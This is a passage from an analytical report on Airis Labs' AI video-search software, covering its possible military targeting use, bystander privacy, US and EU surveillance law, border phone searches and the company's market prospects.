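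Analysts make mistakes, which is a good reason to try software like Airis's. But this also weakens the case for relying on them as the safeguard, because the same people who miss targets on their own have to notice the software's errors. A fault in a shared model can also do more damage than one tired analyst misreading a clip, because it can put the same mistake in front of every analyst who uses the model.

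### The Tehran cameras

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes of their war with Iran. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Israel had tracked his guards through Tehran's traffic cameras. According to CTech's summary of the report, *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*, Israel had hacked nearly all of the cameras years earlier and was sending their encrypted footage to its own servers. One camera near Khamenei's compound showed where bodyguards and drivers parked.

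Algorithms used this material to build profiles of the guards' routines, which intelligence officers call patterns of life. The profiles included the guards' addresses, their working hours and, most usefully, whom they protected. The cameras were one of hundreds of sources, along with intercepted communications and human agents.

The Associated Press investigation *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) supports the central claim with two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. They may be the same people who spoke to the Financial Times, so the confirmation may not be independent. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the agency's questions.

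People clearly made the final decision in this case. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times account that the CIA learned Khamenei would be at the compound on Saturday morning. US and Israeli leaders then chose to open the war with a daylight strike, and President Trump gave the order. CTech adds that a human source confirmed the meeting was going ahead, because such an important target required that level of certainty.

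Cameras can still influence such a decision at the last moment. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's Shin Bet security service, told Kang and Mednick that seeing a person's face on the command center's screen helps officers decide whether to strike. This is useful confirmation if the identification is right, but if software has already labeled the face, the officer may see what the label suggests.

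The killing of Khamenei is one of the strongest examples for the argument that a person decides. Planning took months, the target was one very well-known man, and a source unrelated to the cameras confirmed where he would be. Few other targets get this much attention. One person familiar with the process described it to the Financial Times as an "assembly line with a single product: targets", and an agent may not have confirmed the location of a local commander much lower on the list.

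Even extensive surveillance left room for error. Israel tried to kill Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, in June 2025 and at first believed it had succeeded. It later said he was among those it had killed in the February strikes.

There is no public evidence that Airis took part in the operation. CTech's 9 June 2026 article on the wider effects of the killing puts Airis and Conntour at the center of a shift toward searchable surveillance networks, but doesn't report that either company's software was involved. Berman's account makes an outside supplier seem less likely, since an official told the Financial Times that Israel used AI tools it had developed itself and Unit 8200 did most of the work. A contractor could still have been involved, but the mention of Airis alongside the Tehran story isn't evidence that it had a contract.

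### Targeting in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army had far more potential targets to consider. Kahn and colleagues describe two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, that the army used to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

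The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently, under international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, people exercised much of their judgment when they set the level. A commander who accepts every score above a certain number makes one decision about thousands of people without considering any of them individually. Whether anyone does so later depends on the quality of the review.

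A thorough review could have been feasible. At 20 seconds per name, 26 analysts could get through 37,000 names in one eight-hour shift. At 20 minutes per name, they would need about 60 shifts, or two months. That is a long time in a war, but an army could assign 260 people and finish in a week. How much checking people do depends largely on choices about staffing and pace, which the software supplier doesn't make.

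### When a record becomes part of a targeting decision

The laws of war place their duties on people, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or minimize harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires them to treat that person as one. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but the duties to verify targets and take feasible precautions are also part of customary law, which binds all states.

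A confidence score does not fulfill these duties, because a score of 0.95 for "white van" concerns what is in the picture, while the law requires a judgment about whether the van is a military objective and who is likely to be near it. But software can make more precautions feasible. If an analyst needs less than a minute to search a week of footage for children entering a building, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to look. This may be the best legal argument for products like Airis's, though a search that finds no children is weak evidence that none are there.

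A searchable record becomes part of a targeting decision when someone relies on it to answer a legal question about an attack. An archived entry such as "White van, Market Street, 17:45" takes on that role when an analyst cites it as evidence that a gunman uses the van, or when a planner uses it to predict where the van will be tomorrow. The software may have created the entry months earlier for another purpose, with an error tolerance suited to a search tool. The parking habits of Khamenei's guards likewise mattered because they helped to locate someone else.

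Someone should therefore check the identification again before anyone relies on it, by opening the footage, looking for evidence against the identification and finding out whether the supporting records come from independent sources. This should happen before the record enters a target file, because a commander who reads "vehicle linked to gunman" in a summary may have no way of knowing that the link began as a similarity score.

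US policy covers this stage only indirectly. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues cited Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of 2023 as the national policy on human oversight of force. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it concerns autonomy in weapon systems, and a program that searches video is not a weapon. An officer who approves a strike with a conventional missile could satisfy the directive even if nobody had checked the record that led to the target, although the duty to verify would still apply.

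The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. Analysts also can't learn from training how often a particular product is wrong.

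## Police and border use, and the privacy of people in the footage

CTech does not name the law enforcement and customs agencies that work with Airis. Airis has not described a police or customs project, so outsiders cannot tell what these customers search for or whose footage they load. But the product's basic design affects privacy because it puts recordings from many sources into a single searchable store.

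### When footage changes purpose

A recording's purpose changes when someone uses it for a reason other than the one its owner made it or handed it over for. The Tehran traffic cameras, which Iran's government used first and Israeli intelligence used later, are an extreme example.

Police used recordings made for other purposes long before AI, for example by asking a shopkeeper for a tape of the pavement outside. The work involved limited how often they did this, because a detective had to guess that a tape might be useful, collect it and watch it. With a searchable archive, an officer can run another search in seconds without choosing the recordings in advance.

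This makes it possible to find bystanders. Suppose a woman with a red backpack walks past the white van in the invented clip from Market Street. While the clip is in a detective's folder, she is practically anonymous because nobody would look for her there. Once software has described the clip, a search for "woman with red backpack" can return it, with a place and time, alongside every other recording of someone who looks like her. If a few of those show her outside a clinic on Tuesday mornings, the store contains part of her medical history, although no camera operator meant to record it.

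How much the purpose changes depends on where the footage came from. Someone who uploads a clip in a public post chooses to show it to strangers, but the woman with the backpack didn't make that choice. Using the clip to find the two people who ran from the van is close to the uploader's reason for posting it. Deleting the post later doesn't remove a copy that an agency has already saved.

A volunteered phone clip has a clearer purpose, because the witness gave it to the police to help investigate a collision. If immigration officers later search it for a passer-by, the witness has helped with something they never agreed to and might have refused. Witnesses who learn of this may not share their next clip, so the police have a practical reason to use each clip only for its original purpose. They could label each one with its case and a deletion date, setting limits similar to those in the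 agreements that businesses sign when they join Fusus.

A seized phone is the most intrusive of the four sources. It can contain years of video from inside homes, including footage of friends and children unconnected with the case, and its owner didn't consent. A current American dispute shows when software like Airis's would matter. According to Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone* (2026), officers at Boston's airport took the phone of Andrew Lattarulo, an immigration lawyer, in September 2025, kept it for eight days and copied everything on it. The copy is in an unreadable format, and the government wants to convert and search it. On 13 November 2026 a federal judge barred the search for now, finding that Lattarulo would probably succeed in arguing that the government was retaliating for his public criticism. Nothing suggests that Airis is involved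 in the case.

It is harder to tell when a city camera's purpose has changed, because the original purpose is often as vague as "public safety". The camera also records everyone who passes, and they can't practically refuse. One camera reveals little about any of them, but a network that can re-identify people across cameras could follow a woman from her bus stop to a clinic, even if the city installed every camera to watch traffic.

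### The arguments for and against

Investigators who want such software first cite the time it would save. They have in mind results like Axon's hit-and-run case, and in a kidnapping the hours saved could decide whether the victim lives. They can also point to the volunteers who used video to trace missing Israelis in October 2023. Staff would also have to watch less footage of killings and abuse if the software first describes each clip in words, because an investigator can then open only the relevant ones. Someone must still watch those closely enough to check the descriptions.

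There is a privacy argument for the software. An officer who uses it to search for a white van sees mainly white vans, rather than everybody who appears in ten hours of street video. The software can also log each search so that a supervisor can later find out who looked for what, whereas there is no log of what an officer noticed while watching a tape.

Critics reply that the software has to examine everyone before it can find the van. Police traditionally needed some reason to look into a person's movements, whereas a searchable store records movements before anyone has a reason to look. Supporters can answer that the descriptions do little harm until someone searches them. This is a good answer as long as the agency restricts searches and somebody outside the investigating team reads the logs. It gets weaker the longer the agency keeps the footage, because later officials may want to run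 searches that today's officials would not.

Protests are the hardest case for supporters to defend. A marcher's video of the crowd can be used to list who was there, and people who expect this may stay at home. The effect is hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record of their reasons. But some people do change their behavior to avoid searches. George Anibowei, a Texas immigration lawyer and US citizen whose phone border agents have searched at least five times, now leaves his work phone behind when he travels, according to his request for a Supreme Court hearing, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anibowei, 2026). Supporters can point out that crowd footage also helps to identify someone who attacks a marcher, even if the attacker is a police officer. That justifies searching for the attacker but not for everyone who attended.

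Misidentification becomes more likely as the store grows. Suppose a city loads 100,000 clips and each shows 12 passers-by. If a face search wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, the expected number of false matches is:

100,000 × 12 ÷ 100,000 = 12

Some of the 12 might be the same person in different clips, but police could visit any of them. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched his driver's license photograph to a poor surveillance image of someone else. Supporters answer that eyewitnesses also pick out the wrong person, and that video can clear a suspect. Both points are true, and they support using a match as a lead that police must confirm by other means. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone.

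### What happened with Webloc

The best-documented recent example of a surveillance product changing purpose is Webloc, which is not an Airis Labs product and contains location records from phone apps and digital advertising rather than video. Former members of Israeli special forces and intelligence units founded its developer, Cobwebs Technologies, which merged in 2023 with Penlink, an American surveillance company. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the product using contracts, leaked manuals and public records.

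According to a 2021 sales document, Webloc gave access to records from as many as 500 million devices. Customers could draw a line around an area, list the phones that had been there and follow those phones elsewhere. A later contract document offered three years of past records. The records use an advertising number instead of a name, but the sales document explains how to infer a person's home and workplace from where the phone is at night and during the day.

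Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Webloc with money from a state border security fund and said in an internal report that the purchase was for sex trafficking investigations. The same report describes using it to investigate burglaries and the theft of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars. The search for the cigarette thief led officers to a bar where the suspect worked, an apartment, and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend. Police also used Webloc to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

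US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought licenses for Webloc and a companion product worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. In 2023 its parent department had found that ICE and other units broke federal law in how they bought phone location data, and ICE said it had stopped using such data late that year. Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and combat trafficking, and that its data suppliers obtain users' consent and remove sensitive locations.

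The Tucson report suggests that the software helped with the thefts, so the police could argue that they were getting good value from something they already owned. But this is also how a product's purpose widens, because once an agency has paid for a license, using it on a minor case costs almost nothing extra. The same would be true of video. A phone has a unique number and goes home with its owner, so Webloc is better at following one person. But video shows what people were doing and whom they were with, and it also captures people who left their phones at home.

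Citizen Lab did not measure how often agencies misuse Webloc, and its examples come from places where records became public. But outside checks seem weak. When the Texas Observer asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers about the companion product, Tangles, none could cite a court record that mentioned it. A defendant who doesn't know that police used a tool can't challenge its accuracy or legality.

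### American law on stored footage

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. But the protection applies only to searches. Under the main test, police conduct is a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. People have traditionally had little such expectation on a public street.

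*Carpenter v. United States* changed this for phone records in 2018, when the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search by obtaining seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Such records cover everyone, reach back in time, and reveal all of a person's movements with very little effort. A searchable archive of city video has much the same features. However, the Court wrote that it was not calling into question conventional tools "such as security cameras".

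The Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to obtain Google's records of phones within 150 meters of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then further movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though it covered only about two hours and a private company held the data. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant.

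In *Chatrie*, the Court listed photographs among the private materials that users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them, so police will probably need a warrant to get someone's unpublished clips from an online account. The Court also rejected the argument that a search can be too short to count, which would matter if courts ever treated video archives like phone records.

It is uncertain whether they will, and lower courts have disagreed about long-term recording. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore program in which aircraft photographed about 90% of the city for much of each day. People were only dots in the pictures, but police could trace the dots backward and forward in time from a crime. The same year, another appeals court ruled that police had not conducted a search when they watched a man's house with fixed cameras for about 18 months. Under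 these precedents, police almost certainly need no warrant to look up footage of one street corner from one afternoon. A system that follows one person across a city for weeks is much closer to the Baltimore case.

Police need no warrant to read a public post, and a witness can hand over a clip without asking the people in it. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. That warrant must describe what they are looking for, so searching a copy of the phone's data years later for evidence of an unrelated crime may require a new one. *Chatrie* concerned data that police demanded from a company, and did not settle whether an agency can avoid the warrant requirement by buying such data instead, as Webloc's customers do.

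### Phones at the border

A customs agency has far more freedom than a police force. On 17 September 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled in *United States v. Alisigwe* that officers need no suspicion to search a traveler's phone. The court reasoned that a phone is property, that a country may control who and what enters it, and that looking for evidence of crime among arriving travelers is part of that control.

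Orin Kerr, a law professor, disagrees in Reason's *Second Circuit Rejects Limits on Border Searches of Cell Phones* (2026). He argues that border searches exist to stop forbidden goods, collect duties and enforce immigration law, but nobody can hide a person in a phone and its data isn't subject to tariffs. He thinks officers search phones for ordinary criminal evidence and should need a warrant, at least for citizens. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Second Circuit Allows Government to Search Electronic Devices at the Border* (2026) that the ruling also endangers freedom of speech and the press, since phones hold people's private thoughts and contacts.

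Seven federal appeals courts now hold that border officers never need a warrant to search a phone, and two require one in some cases. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, requires a warrant unless officers are looking for digital contraband. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, requires one unless they are looking for evidence of crimes connected with the border. Anibowei asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to settle the question. In September, the government waived its right to respond, according to the court's docket.

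US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 11 times as many as in 2012, and almost a quarter of the searches were of US citizens, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) limits its officers more than most of the courts do. Its directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), in force since 1 January, allows an officer to scroll through a phone by hand without suspicion. Connecting equipment to copy or analyze the contents is an "advanced search", which requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern. Loading a traveler's videos into software like Airis's would almost certainly count as one. Officers also may not intentionally use the phone to open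 files stored only online. Because these limits are agency policy, CBP can change them without a vote in Congress.

### Federal rules on face recognition

Congress has not passed a general law on police use of face recognition, so the limits on local police come mostly from states, cities and court settlements like Detroit's. In April 2025, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

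A Homeland Security rule in force since 26 December 2025 expanded face recognition at the border by allowing officers to photograph all noncitizens when they enter or leave the country. This lets officers compare a traveler in front of them with official photographs. The rule doesn't by itself authorize a search for the traveler's face in stored street video.

### European Union law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Police forces follow a separate law, Directive 2016/680. They may reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorizes it and the use is necessary and proportionate. They may process biometric data, such as face embeddings, only where strictly necessary.

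The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds rules for particular uses of AI. Article 2 excludes systems that their makers sell, or customers use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters for Airis because of its range of customers. According to the Act's introductory text, the Act covers a system sold for both military purposes and law enforcement, and it also covers a military system if someone later uses it for policing.

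Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and has applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. An agency that used software to gather public posts in bulk and index every face for later identification would probably break this rule. Searching the footage from one investigation for a particular suspect or a white van is a different activity.

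Another ban covers identifying people in public places in real time, by face or other biometric features, for law enforcement. Exceptions allow it for finding victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and police must first get approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

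Police have more freedom with recorded footage, which makes up much of what Airis says it handles. Under Article 26, a force searching recordings for a particular suspect's face must get approval beforehand or within 48 hours. It doesn't need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts about the crime. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a real threat or a missing person, and police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. The Act originally set August 2026 for these duties to start, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, so a police force would have to confirm which date applies.

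These rules focus on biometrics, but a search can find bystanders without using biometrics. A search for a red backpack matches clothing and objects, so it probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of biometric identification, although data protection rules still apply. Critics see this as a gap, with good reason, because a distinctive coat can be enough to follow someone for an afternoon.

The national security exclusion can leave an agency largely outside the AI Act while its suppliers remain subject to other EU law. Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare found that Hungary's domestic intelligence service had used Webloc since at least 2022, the first confirmed use of such a product in Europe. Citizen Lab's legal objection is based largely on the GDPR. It says apps probably cannot lawfully pass data collected to run a game or show an advertisement to companies that supply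 government surveillance.

### Different customers, different rules

The same program can therefore be almost unregulated in one office and tightly restricted in another. The table gives the main rules for five uses of software like Airis's.

| Customer and use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Army searches drone footage from a war | Outside the AI Act; the laws of war apply | Military policy and the laws of war |
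| Intelligence agency searches public posts | Outside the AI Act if solely for national security; national law applies | No warrant needed to read public posts; intelligence rules apply |
| Police search recorded video for a suspect's face | Approval in advance or within 48 hours, with an exception for first identification | No general federal law; state and local rules vary |
| Police search the same video for a van | Police data protection rules | Usually no warrant for public places; long-term tracking is disputed |
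| Customs agency analyzes a traveler's phone | National search powers and data protection rules; AI Act duties may apply if it identifies people | No warrant under seven appeals courts; CBP's own policy requires suspicion or a security concern |

Footage can also move from one row to another. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) states that if it passes a copy of a phone's contents to Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, for investigation, the receiving agency's policy applies to the copy and CBP's own directive no longer does. The restrictions on searching the same video may therefore change. A store that combines footage from several agencies would need to track which rules apply to each recording, and Airis has not said whether its software does this.

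## The investment case and the market

None of Airis's investors has published a full business case. Statements from TLV Partners, PSG Equity and Eyal Waldman cover parts of it, and the rest follows from what anyone putting $31 million into the company would have to believe:

1. Governments hold more footage than their analysts can review.
2. Software can make that footage usable.
3. Governments will buy the software from a startup.
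4. Trials will turn into lasting contracts.
5. Airis will keep its advantage as general-purpose AI models improve.

The evidence is good at the top of this list and gets thinner further down.

### Footage and software

TLV Partners writes that a single day of footage from one incident can exceed an intelligence agency's entire capacity for analysis. TLV gives no figures, but few people in the field would dispute the general point. However, an unmet need doesn't create a budget. Agencies have left most of their footage unwatched for years, and this doesn't appear as a cost in anyone's accounts. A police chief who buys the software still has to pay the analysts, so spending goes up unless the department cuts hours elsewhere. Such products probably sell best after a disaster in which someone missed important footage.

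The published research gives good reason to think that software can make footage usable, at least for search and first descriptions. There is more doubt about Airis's own product than about the technology. Because the evidence applies to software in general, it also makes it easier for a customer to choose another supplier's software.

### Buying from a startup

The Israeli defense ministry's research directorate placed more than NIS 1 billion in orders with startups and defense-technology companies in 2026, according to Israel National News' *Israeli defense startups top $5B in IPOs and acquisitions* (2026). The Israeli military has adopted technology from more than 100 startups, according to a study by the investment firm Protego Ventures cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's defense-tech reaches record $40.8b. in funding*.

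However, orders have not grown with the number of startups. The Protego study puts orders at NIS 1.22 billion for 2024 and NIS 1.08 billion for 2025, while the number of active Israeli defense startups rose from around 150 to roughly 350 in 18 months. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel shifts toward ‘Defense-Tech Nation’ as start-ups surge to $3b. in funding* puts the number of startups filling ministry orders at about 800, evidently using a wider definition. If 800 companies shared NIS 1 billion equally, each would get NIS 1.25 million, enough to employ perhaps two engineers for a year.

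Israel has only one main military buyer. "We are a single address," Col. Yishai Kohn of the research directorate said in Globes' *Israeli defense-tech startups attract $1b in investment* (2025). Airis therefore needs customers abroad, and it has more to approach because it also works with police and customs agencies.

A war record helps Israeli defense startups sell abroad. Udi Oster, co-founder of the Israeli-led robotics startup Aitan, told Demarest (2026), in *Aitan, battle-tested by IDF, raises $41 million*, that many countries look for battle-tested systems and distrust those untested in combat. Lital Leshem, a co-founder of Protego, agrees that the experience is valuable but says a startup must also meet foreign customers' requirements and comply with their purchasing rules. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense-tech investment set to nearly triple to $1 billion in 2026*, she adds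 that some of her firm's investors, nearly all of them American, worry that boycotts and sanctions will limit Israeli companies' sales in the United States and Europe.

Some governments would also prefer a domestic supplier. The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026) covers the November launch of an Emirati company that offers its own defense management software, amid a push for AI under national control. The company promises a single picture of events, much as Airis does. A ministry that wants domestic software for its most sensitive data may reject Airis however well its product performs.

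### Signs of demand

Airis belongs to the Oracle Defense Ecosystem, a commercial partnership that companies can join without a government purchase. Oracle started the program with ten companies in June 2025 (Oracle, 2025). Airis joined that October, and Oracle added ten more companies in June 2026 (Oracle, 2026). Members can work with Oracle's sales team, list products in its online marketplace, get advice from procurement specialists and use secure offices. Oracle also helps them meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules and says this can save months of work.

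That is a real help to a company of about 50 people, especially one without a long history in Washington. Oracle benefits too, because members' products can bring customers to its cloud. Oracle's decision to admit Airis suggests that it saw some commercial promise, but doesn't show that any agency has paid Airis. Still, one of the first ten members, Whitespace, recently deployed its software on Oracle's portable computers for classified work with the Royal Navy.

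No one has publicly named the US Army program, which makes it weaker evidence. CTech describes it only as a program for speeding up the integration of new technologies, and iHLS refers to US military "programs" in the plural. It could be Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of AI). *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) describes ARIA as a way for the Army to work directly with technology companies, and reports that the Army was asking for new proposals in January. CTech's description would also fit several other Army programs, and there is no public link between Airis and ARIA.

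The Army's small-business research contracts are a less likely match. The U.S. Army's *Army awards $15M in small business funding to develop technologies for soldiers* (2022) describes them as open to small companies based in the United States. Airis would presumably have to apply through an American subsidiary, and the ownership rules could still exclude it. Even if the right program were identified, it would still be unclear whether the Army pays Airis, lends it footage for a trial or only advises it.

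PSG's investment may be the best public sign that Airis has paying customers. Growth investors normally examine a company's accounts and contracts before they invest, and they seldom back one with no sales. But PSG could have accepted small revenues in return for a low price, and outsiders can't judge this because Airis has not disclosed its valuation. The Next Web suggests that the 18 months after the launch (to November 2027) will show whether buyers should worry that the company says little about its customers, revenue and performance.

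### From a pilot to a budget

A pilot is a small trial in which an agency tests a product with some of its staff. In the US military, a research or innovation office often pays for the pilot. If the users like the product, a different office usually has to request money to buy and maintain it, and Congress has to approve the request. The Air Force's innovation arm calls the funding gap between a prototype and full deployment the "valley of death", according to Dallas Innovates' *BILT Is Among 3 Texas Companies to Land New AFWERX/SpaceWERX Funding*.

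The wait for US government funding can by itself cause a small company to fail. The government's financial year starts on 1 October, and the president normally sends Congress the budget request in the preceding February. If an Army pilot of Airis's software ended successfully in March 2027, the request for the year starting that October would normally be finished already. The first regular chance of new funding would come in October 2028, 19 months later. Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a temporary budget, which generally doesn't allow new programs to start.

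Airis plans to grow to about 100 people. If each costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, waiting those 19 months would cost:

100 × $200,000 × 19 / 12 ≈ $31.7 million

That is slightly more than the whole Series B. Airis would still have work from other customers, but a company can run out of money this way even when its users are satisfied.

Schemes meant to close the gap are slow or small. In May 2023 the Army offered five businesses up to $75 million through its CATALYST scheme, which combines Army money with contributions from larger contractors. The scheme aims to reduce the risk that small firms' technology never gets into use (Smoot, 2023, *Army SBIR CATALYST pilot offers five businesses up to $75M*). The first fully funded award, nearly $16.8 million to Solvus Global, came 22 months later (Smoot, 2025, *Army SBIR CATALYST Award Ignites New Era of Innovation and Collaboration*).

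Congress also gives the Pentagon a fund for buying finished products from small and unconventional suppliers. The fund received $100 million for 2022 and $150 million for 2023, which together supported 21 programs at an average of just under $12 million each (Department of Defense, 2024). It grew to $300 million in 2024, for up to 19 projects. By comparison, the Pentagon makes thousands of small-business research awards in a typical year. These numbers show how few companies get this kind of help, but they don't give a failure rate, since some pilots find money elsewhere and others deserve to end.

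Some do get through, including Teleidoscope, a California company that makes visual tracking software. It received money from the same fund and then won a $100 million contract for cameras that watch the airspace around Washington, according to GovCon Wire's *Teleidoscope awarded $100M contract to manufacture AI-based airspace camera*. The Pentagon's innovation unit found Teleidoscope's camera ten times as effective as existing ones at half the cost. The company was improving equipment in an existing air defense system, which probably made it easier to find a permanent buyer. It also had a clear comparison with the old equipment.

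Police and customs agencies can buy more quickly. A city can pay for software from its annual budget or a grant, as Tucson did with Webloc. These contracts tend to be smaller, but a few dozen could support Airis while it waits for the Army.

### Palantir's Maven

Project Maven, Airis's main rival for US military work, took years to become a permanent program even though the Pentagon created it. It began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery with AI. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts. In 2023 the project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery and maps, and became a program of record, according to Palantir. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans, so its managers don't have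 to find new money after every trial.

Palantir's product is the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the US military used in the war against Iran. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for it with a ceiling of $480 million. A year later it added $795 million, without changing the end date of May 2029, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. The new ceiling is:

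$480 million + $795 million = $1.275 billion

DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports that Pentagon leaders expected many more military users. HigherGov, a database of government purchases, lists the award as sole source, meaning that Palantir had no competitor. The contract's ceiling, the most the Pentagon can order under it, averages $255 million a year, more than four times what Airis has raised in total, though actual spending may be lower. A separate Army-led contract worth $99.8 million extended Maven beyond the regional commands that first used it.

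In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. Bloomberg Government saw his memo, which promises "stable funding" and puts the system at the center of plans to connect sensors with weapons (*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Every US regional command already uses it. A market summary from AllMind AI mentions $2.3 billion over five years but doesn't make clear whether this is a Pentagon budget or Palantir's own target, so the contract ceiling is a safer guide to the program's size.

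User numbers are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. But a Palantir executive told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis. One of the figures may include everyone with an account. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Army and Palantir reached a $10 billion framework agreement in July 2025. It merged 75 existing contracts and covers much more than Maven.

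Airis would struggle to replace a system as well established as Maven. It has a better chance of supplying something Maven's users lack, perhaps searchable records from seized phones and public posts. Ilana Averkin of HiCenter Ventures, which organized a startup forum in Haifa, similarly advises Israeli startups to build components that fit into the big contractors' systems instead of competing with them. Airis's founders have inside knowledge of Palantir, and Oracle's program gives members access to Palantir's software, so this would be a natural route. But Palantir could later build the same feature itself.

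Airis Labs' competitors besides Palantir include Helsing in Europe, Anduril and Scale AI's defense unit in the United States, and two newer Israeli companies, BlueGreen Vision and ION-X, according to The Next Web.

### Export licenses and foreign ownership

Under Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007, a company generally needs one license to market controlled defense products abroad and another to export them. The controls also cover technical knowledge. Whether Airis needs a license for a particular sale depends on how the Defense Ministry classifies the software and on who is buying it. Sales of the same product to a police force and an army could therefore fall under different procedures.

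Licensing can delay a sale or rule out a country, and the policy can change while a company is negotiating. In November 2021, after the scandal over the spyware company NSO Group, Israeli media reported that the ministry had cut its list of approved countries for cyber exports from 102 to 37. Four years later, according to Globes, it was planning to loosen another part of the system by removing barriers to marketing some classified products in more than 100 countries. If Airis's software is among those products, the change would make it easier to look for customers, though exports could still need approval.

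American rules matter more for the company's current plans. The Pentagon can buy unclassified software from an Israeli supplier, and Israel is among the countries it exempts from many "Buy American" restrictions. Classified work is harder because both the contractor and its staff need security clearances, and officials examine whether foreigners own, control or could influence the company. A foreign-owned business usually does such work through an American subsidiary with cleared American directors. For the most sensitive material, the owners may have to give up nearly all control over that subsidiary.

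Airis has not said whether it has such a subsidiary or a clearance. An American lead investor doesn't remove the issue, because the parent company is registered in Israel and has not disclosed how its shares are divided.

These rules also weaken one of Airis's main selling points, its immediate feedback from real operations. If a US agency runs the software on secret footage, most of the developers in Tel Aviv probably won't be able to see the clips it got wrong. Cleared American staff could describe the errors in general terms, but fixing the model that way would be slower.

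An American partner can solve part of the problem. Globes reports that the Israeli drone maker UVision won a $982 million deal to supply attack drones to the US Army with the American company Mistral. Airis could likewise let a cleared contractor sell and run its software in return for a share of the revenue.

### Whether better general models erase the advantage

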